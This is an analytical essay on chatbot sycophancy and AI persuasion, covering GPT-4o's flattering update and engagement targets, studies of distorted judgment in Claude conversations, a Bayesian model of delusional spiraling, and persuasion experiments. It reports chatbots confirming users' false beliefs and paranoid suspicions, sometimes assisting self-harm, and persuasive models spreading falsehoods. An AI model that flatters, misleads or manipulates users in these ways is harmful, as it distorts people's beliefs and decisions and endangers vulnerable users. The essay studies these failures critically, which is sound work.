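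After the protests, OpenAI said that requests for GPT-4o's warmth had directly influenced its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style. A warm chatbot can still tell people they are wrong, so this does not mean that OpenAI brought the sycophancy back. But customers may say they miss a model's warmth when they actually miss its sycophancy, and a company that trains on their feedback has to work out which they mean.

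OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests, about nine and a half months after withdrawing HH. This supports the view that developers can correct such harm, but the retirement was easier because most users had moved to newer models and OpenAI risked losing few paying customers.

### Usage targets and advertising

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before the launch of GPT-5, says that the company does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH, the sycophantic update, had won on daily returns, so OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still repeat the mistake.

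OpenAI has been under strong pressure to increase use of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Schechner and colleagues found that his memo called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. A person who worked on GPT-4o said the signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

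OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information traced the slowdown in growth to the launch of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered after GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at office work.

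This is some evidence for the first premise of the case for catastrophe, that firms lose users when they stop optimizing for engagement. But personality and ability changed together both times, so these figures can't be used to tell how much users cared about the warmth. OpenAI also lost some goodwill in April by flattering people too much, which suggests that obvious sycophancy hurts a firm in the market.

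Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want more conversations. A subscriber pays the same however much they chat, and heavy use costs more to serve. On an ad-funded service, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, and by 31 August ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in October.

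In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it does not optimise for time spent, and that it puts trust ahead of revenue. It also keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, so it earns no ad revenue directly from these most sensitive conversations. However, it could still earn revenue from them indirectly, because someone who comes to rely on ChatGPT for comfort may also ask it what to buy.

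Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's ad business, has said that some advertising partners want things that OpenAI refuses to do, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. OpenAI could also sell more ads without making anyone chat for longer, since fewer than half of eligible American users currently see them. But Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites a forecast in which the number of commercial chats grows about eightfold by 2030 while the share of chats carrying ads rises only from 20% to 28%. Most of that growth would have to come from people using ChatGPT more.

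### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Newer models seem much less likely to encourage people in serious trouble. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety rules 99% of the time, compared with 86% for earlier ones. An outside study by the City University of New York and King's College London also reported that GPT-5.2 was safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less.

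Everyday flattery, by contrast, may be getting worse. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. Both findings could be right if developers have concentrated on delusions and self-harm, which cause the most alarm, and have done less about ordinary flattery.

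Mild sycophancy is hard to recognise in a few conversations. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. Told in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, it replied "Broadly, yes". The journalist saw a slight shift towards the user's opinion, but a chatbot that consistently attributed loneliness to social media would give the same two answers.

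A better test would put the same claim to the model many times, sometimes as the user's own opinion and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare how often it agreed in each case. With enough questions, a developer could detect an increase in sycophancy too small for any user to notice. The developer would then have to decide how large an increase should stop the release of a model that users prefer.

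## Claude conversations and other studies of distorted judgment

OpenAI's estimates of users in distress cover people who show signs of a crisis. They would miss a healthy person whom a chatbot leaves with a false belief or a message they regret sending. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this wider kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the team used company data that outsiders cannot see.

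### What the Claude study measured

The conversations are a random sample of consumer use between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion: the user comes to believe something false.
- Value judgment distortion: the user adopts a view of what is right or important that does not reflect their own values.
- Action distortion: the user does something that conflicts with their own values, or lets Claude do it for them.

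The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly convince this person that the land is scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

Transcripts rarely show people's values or what they do afterwards. The team therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe. In their guidelines, reality distortion potential is mild if a chatbot calls a rumour linking 5G masts to Covid "interesting to consider" without giving the scientific consensus. It is severe if a user wants to bet their life savings on predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and the chatbot says this could be "a genuine edge".

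To protect privacy, the study used software to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with nothing relevant in them, such as most coding conversations, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one's potential for distorted judgment. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The table combines the team's results with approximate figures from Anthropic's summary of the study.

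| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

The team compared Opus's ratings with human ones on 50 conversations. The two matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

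Fifty conversations are also too few to check such a rare category. The 0.076% with severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in a hundred as severe, those mistakes alone could produce that number. Other errors make the rates too low. In a separate test, the screening step discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues call the signs of actual distortion a lower bound because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check those ratings against. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

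### What users asked for

When Claude distorted reality, it usually agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented facts. Some users presented technical glitches and chance meetings as proof that someone was watching them, and Claude replied "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". More often the doubtful claim was about what another person thought or felt. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation.

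In other conversations, Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude complied, so reducing sycophancy would not be enough to solve the problem.

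The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Someone who uses Claude mainly for personal advice therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall average. The potential was also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

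Some of this is harmless. A person who asks for help with a difficult message may get one that says exactly what they mean. Friends also take sides after hearing only one person's account, and the study did not compare Claude with friends.

### The rise over time and users' approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

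The cause of the increase is unknown. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Newer models also make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people may have used the ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. If so, a change in how people use or rate Claude is a more likely cause than an increase in flattery by the models.

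Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for all three kinds of distortion and in every domain. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. But when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, their ratings stayed above average, and most of them kept believing it.

People can recognise a message that backfired, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it. A model trained on these ratings might therefore write fewer regrettable messages but confirm more false beliefs. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

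Developers often use such feedback indirectly, through a preference model like the one Meta trained to predict hearts. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 situations that might lead a chatbot to undermine the user's judgment, such as a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 that most often produced bad replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The team repeatedly drew N of these replies and kept the one the preference model scored highest, so a larger N meant stronger selection.

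Suppose half of the replies undermine the user's judgment and N is 4. A preference model whose scores are unrelated to this will pick a bad reply half the time. One that always scores bad replies lower will pick one only when all four are bad, which happens 0.5⁴ or about 6% of the time. One that always scores them higher will pick one about 94% of the time. Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the first, since stronger selection barely changed the share of bad replies. So this reward did not push Claude towards distorting people's judgment, as raw approval might have, but it did not reliably push Claude away from it. The situations were artificial and the software that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

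### Experiments on flattery and warmth

Chatbots seem to take the user's side more than people do. Before their experiments on flattery, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

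The experiments, which had 2,405 participants, also tested two simple remedies. Some participants were told that a reply came from an AI, and others that the same reply came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but flattery affected their judgment just as much. Changing a reply's tone from warm to neutral made no difference to flattery's effect either. The effect also depended little on personality or familiarity with AI, so it is not confined to people who are already vulnerable.

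Participants received either approval or criticism, never a neutral reply, so some of the measured gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to test because participants often took them as approval.

Warmth may still matter, because training a model to sound warm can change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on about 3,700 replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

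The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to about 12 when users said they were sad. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages.) Three of the models were also retrained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the retraining itself did not cause the extra errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

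Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their effect on people, and commercial developers can reward accuracy alongside warmth. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's decision to give GPT-4o's replacements more of its warmth.

### Conversations that ended badly

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied severe cases, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families had. Many of these people came through a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as delusional claims or declarations of love, and its labels matched the human raters' majority label 78% of the time.

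The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to about 10%.

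These figures do not measure how common such cases are, because the team chose people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may receive nearly as much flattery, so it cannot show that flattery caused the harm.

The sample is also a poor guide to whether people can recognise what is happening to them, because someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret is unlikely to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. In most cases, the volunteer or a relative had realised that something was wrong. In the Claude study, by contrast, most users who acted on false beliefs showed no sign of doubt by the end of the conversation.

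### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Even someone who reasons correctly can reach false conclusions if they misjudge what determines a chatbot's responses.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is plotting against them. They assume the chatbot agrees with true claims 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. Each agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by three:

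1:9 → 3:9 → 9:9 → 27:9

After the chatbot agrees three times, the user's belief has risen from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. The arithmetic is right, but a chatbot that always agrees would have said the same thing whether or not the colleague was plotting, so its agreement is not evidence. The user has also treated three replies from one chatbot as if they came from three independent witnesses.

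Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of this process. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the simulation, this user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

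1. The user states an opinion, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It usually reports one of them at random. But with probability π, it reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief, which affects the opinion they state next.

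Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false answer at any point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half the conversations, because the chatbot echoed whichever opinion the user stated first.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem. When the user states the false answer, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Each report multiplies the user's odds for the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Even if every report is true, a user who hears 12 more for the false answer than for the true one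 will be over 99% sure of the false answer.

### Why warnings did not remove the effect

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user, who now knew exactly how the chatbot worked except for the value of π, which they had to infer from its replies. False certainty became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

The colleague example helps to explain why. Suppose a warning convinces the user that there is an even chance that the chatbot agrees with everything. The probability of three agreements is then:

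- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.86
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.51

With the warning, the user's belief rises from 10% to only 16%, instead of 75%. It still rises because the chatbot might be honest, so a careful reasoner has to give its agreement some weight. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with everything, the user will gradually recognise it as a flatterer, and their belief will fall back towards 10%.

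Sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot flatters only some of the time. In the simulation, false certainty among warned users became less common once the rate of sycophancy, π, reached 0.6, because the sycophancy was then obvious. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts misled these users more than one that lied, probably because carefully chosen facts look more like honest reporting.

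The remaining effect is small. Probability theory implies that someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how their evidence arises has at most about a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer. The warned user is unsure of π, so this limit applies to their average chance across all the values of π they consider possible. The chance can exceed the limit for a particular value.

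Unlike the simulated user, real people can check a claim with a friend or a newspaper, which may protect them. But they may also enjoy the flattery, which could make them more vulnerable. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. They also cite experiments in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others welcomed it. The model therefore shows that better reasoning would not protect everyone, but not that ideal reasoning would have failed these two men.

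### Rare harms at large scale

Sharma and colleagues work out what their rates would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

That is 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. On the same assumption, 48,000 would contain signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. These figures are illustrative, because other chatbots and their users may differ from Claude and its users.

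These figures also count conversations rather than people. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million such conversations in a year, which could mean 28 million people having one each or 280,000 people having 100 each. The study analysed each conversation separately, so its data cannot show which is closer to the truth. Even 280,000 affected people would be a serious public health problem, but the danger to civilisation depends on whether the separate harms combine.

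### Whether the distortions add up or cancel out

Individual errors can largely cancel out in a group's overall judgment if they point in different directions. Suppose a million people each estimate a quantity, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error of the group's average has a standard deviation of 0.01 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.04, that standard deviation rises to about 2 points, and adding more people hardly reduces it. Collective harm therefore depends less on how many people a chatbot misleads than on how far it misleads them in the same direction.

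Sycophancy tends to push people towards whatever they already think, so some of its effects should cancel out across a population. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that always flattered left half of its users certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood, so their average belief stayed at 50%. But nearly all users of an impartial chatbot would have moved towards the truth, so even errors that cancel out can stop a society from learning. These errors can also make agreement harder, because people who were unsure become certain that those who disagree are wrong.

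Other effects do not cancel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people feel more in the right and less willing to apologise, whatever the quarrel was about. If both sides of a dispute consult a flattering chatbot, their errors about who is to blame are opposite, but both make reconciliation less likely. The same could happen between political groups, though the experiments covered only personal disputes.

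The delusions in the Claude study mostly differed from person to person. One user suspected a relative, for example, and another an intelligence agency. But Claude also confirmed false claims about vaccines and HIV that many people already believe. Flattery can entrench such errors across a population, and a modest fall in vaccination can let a disease spread again.

None of these studies measured effects on a whole society. Based on their evidence, the severe cases mainly endanger the people involved and those around them. Everyday flattery is a more likely source of collective harm, because it is far more common and some of its effects are in the same direction for everyone.

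Averages also give equal weight to everyone's judgment, but a flattered minister or general could do more damage than thousands of flattered private citizens, and sensible people elsewhere might not make up for it, however many there were. Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots with the "yes-men" who surround powerful people, and Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to write speeches. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that distorted judgment could contribute to a gradual loss of human influence over society, if people who rely on AI in this way outcompete those who do not.

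## Persuasive assistants: the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 and the experiments since

A sycophantic chatbot mostly moves people towards what they already think, but a persuasive one could move them towards what somebody else wants, in private and one person at a time. Two essays contain forecasts of how dangerous this would be, written before chatbots were good enough to test. Researchers have since measured, in experiments on about 100,000 people, how far an assistant can move someone in one conversation and how much of the change lasts.

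### Kokotajlo's forecast: stronger ideologies

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, considers what would happen if AI gradually made persuasion more effective. The tools include recommender systems, chatbots, software that analyses audiences, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next.

Kokotajlo's main concern is ideologies, including religions and political movements. They would use persuasion tools to protect their members from rival ideas and to convert outsiders, which would help them keep more followers and reach more people. The largest would have the most money and data to build better tools, so Kokotajlo expected ideologies to become fewer, stronger and more uniform.

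The people using these tools supply the goals, so none of this requires an AI with goals of its own. Some would even use the tools on themselves, to strengthen beliefs they already hold.

Kokotajlo expected only a modest shift, since progress would be gradual and defences would improve too. But a society that reasons somewhat less well is worse at solving all its problems, including dangers from AI, and more prone to war and sectarian conflict, so he called persuasion tools an existential risk factor. He gave a 5% chance that they would matter more than the usual problem of aligning AI.

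The essay's title also raised the possibility of an AI takeover without agency. Kokotajlo later called that part a mistake, and most of what the essay describes is some people gaining power over others. One reader replied that some values always attract people more than others, and that any change in how people argue and learn, including better education, can alter which ones. On this view, the problem is not really about AI, and AI persuasion deserves special concern only if it changes values unusually suddenly or for the worse. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but answered that technology may now be changing faster than cultures can adapt. The same reader pointed out that changes in values may be permanent, because people who have adopted new values have no reason to want the old ones back.

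### Barnes's forecast: time with a companion

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) begins with reasons to think that persuasion is hard. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of propaganda usually find that it shifts vote shares by a percentage point or two. One explanation is that our ancestors gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change how someone acts on important matters.

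But strangers usually get only a few minutes to persuade someone. Barnes thought that friends and partners have much more influence, and that the main limit on persuasion is the supply of personal attention. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours a week with each user. A single conversation would not have to change users' minds permanently, as long as they came back before the effect wore off.

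Barnes also described how this could happen unintentionally. Asking people whether an answer convinced them is cheaper than paying an expert to check it. A company that trains on naive customer feedback will tend to produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions.

The essay defines three levels of persuasion, each of which would have to work on about half of the people exposed to it.

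| Scenario | What happens to the user | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | The user has been warned that the AI may lie, but after talking to it trusts it more than other sources for at least a few days. | 15% |
| Companion | After some months the user has an emotional bond with the AI. It influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would, and its maker controls what it says. | 30% |
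| Assistant | The user prefers its advice to that of friends on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news. | 30% |

These are probabilities that the technology will be possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. After that point, Barnes would worry more about AI systems seeking power for themselves. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and judged the threat perhaps a tenth as large as the standard alignment failure, in which a capable AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. But the two overlap, and Barnes suggested that a quarter of such failures might involve society-wide persuasion.

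### What one conversation can do

In an early experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change was still there two months later. By 2026 Costello and others had found that chatbots can also talk people into such theories.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. On average, the persuasive conversations moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The team then compared different ways of making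 a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
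| The same selection in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

Irvine and colleagues used the same method of selecting among draft replies to lengthen conversations on Chai. Here the selection used a second model's prediction of how much each reply would change the user's opinion. This made a small open model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so rich companies will not be the only ones with persuasive AI.

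The second model learned from about 56,000 conversations. Barnes had calculated that $100 million could buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, more than 500 times as many. The owner of a popular chatbot would not have to buy them. More data might produce a more persuasive model, though the small gain in commercial models suggests that the method helps less when a model is already good.

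Personal information helped surprisingly little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is evidence against the fear that an assistant will find the perfect argument for each person. But these experiments gave the models a few facts about strangers, such as age and party, rather than months of private conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, perhaps because the model could respond to objections.

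The most persuasive models made many claims that could be checked, and comparisons between strategies suggest that each extra claim added about 0.3 points of persuasion. Many of the claims were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue from information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Still, a company that selected for persuasion would get more falsehoods even if it didn't want them. The team estimated that a model combining the best settings could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

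Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". According to Science in Poland, it was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in earlier elections, and the effect in Canada was nearly three times the American one. In Massachusetts, chatbots moved opinions on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views about it.

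### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether an AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), and the winners of a persuasion tournament among more than 1,100 people. The best could win £1,000. Human and AI persuaders argued in text for the same British policies, and the people they tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to.

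| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
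| AI | Instructions to use information | about 12.9 points |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

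This result partly supports Barnes's evolutionary argument. Given the same time and space, the AI was no better than a well-prepared human, so it had not found a trick that people cannot resist. But nobody who uses an AI to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. The readers' suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and they felt they had learned something from false claims as often as from true ones.

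In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people for their opinions again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points.

### From a stated opinion to what people do

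A person's opinion can move 13 points on a survey without changing how that person lives. To direct what people do over years, an AI would have to produce changes that last, affect action as well as opinion, and withstand everything else those people hear. Experiments have begun to test the first two.

A single conversation can affect small actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat. In the canvasser study, people could give away some of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, while professionals from a firm that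 had raised money for the same charity raised them by 7 pence. When people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

The petition study also found that presenting facts was the chatbot's most effective way to change opinions but its least effective way to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot's effect on opinions is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and chatbots could be more dangerous for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could get someone to change jobs, leave a partner or join a violent movement.

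Repeated conversations could make up for the fading. Suppose an assistant makes one slanted claim a day, each worth 0.3 points, and 40% of any effect survives for a month, about as much as in the 2025 British study. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 3% disappears each day. The total grows until the daily loss equals the daily gain:

0.3 / 0.03 = 10 points

One claim a day would then keep the user's opinion 10 points from where it would otherwise be for as long as they used the assistant. That is about as far as a conversation designed to persuade would move it. This calculation puts numbers on Barnes's argument, but it assumes that the hundredth claim works as well as the first, and people may get bored, hear the other side, or notice the slant. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help test that assumption, from 770 Italian adults who talked to AI systems in four separate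 waves, but four conversations are very different from daily use.

Reaching people is another obstacle. Participants in these studies were paid for their attention, and those in the American election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot and moves each by 3 points, the average change across the electorate is 0.06 points. An advertisement that reaches half of voters and moves each by a quarter as much changes the average by 0.375 points, about six times as much. A company whose assistant people already use every day does not have this problem, so it could have much more influence than a campaign with an equally persuasive chatbot.

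### How the forecasts look in 2026

Barnes described how the world might look after five years, which is now, and after ten. In the middle five-year scenario, companies would improve assistants using user feedback, and the assistants would learn to argue for whatever the user already thought. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this scenario well. Barnes also expected these assistants to present weak versions of opposing arguments, a prediction researchers have tested much less.

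Chatbots have not clearly reached the stronger levels of persuasion. They have shifted the views of people who knew they were dealing with a persuasive AI, but only by a few points on a survey, which is far from making people trust the AI above every other source. The protests over GPT-4o show that some people form strong bonds with a chatbot, but not that half of its users would, or that the bond would let a company choose their opinions. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, 30% of young single people regularly use a companion by now. Even an accurate count of such users would not show whether companions change what people believe after months of use, which is the more important question.

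In a comment on Barnes's essay, Kokotajlo said it focused too much on exotic chatbots. He offered a more mundane scenario for 2026, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of an hour of partisan media. AI did have nearly twice the immediate effect of human persuaders in the British experiments, but those compared conversations, and people mostly watch or read partisan media. Kokotajlo underestimated chatbots, which more than a billion people now use. Expecting a modest overall shift still looks reasonable, since most of the measured effect disappears within months.

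Barnes's estimate that the risk is a tenth of that from standard alignment failure cannot be checked in the same way. The experiments make large short-term effects on opinion more plausible than they seemed in 2021, but they provide little evidence about a permanent loss of good judgment across a society.

### Whether an approval-trained assistant would push people anywhere

In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI which position to argue for. A chatbot trained on user approval has no such instructions. Since people rate agreement highly, it might only confirm what they already think, whether they are socialists or conservatives.

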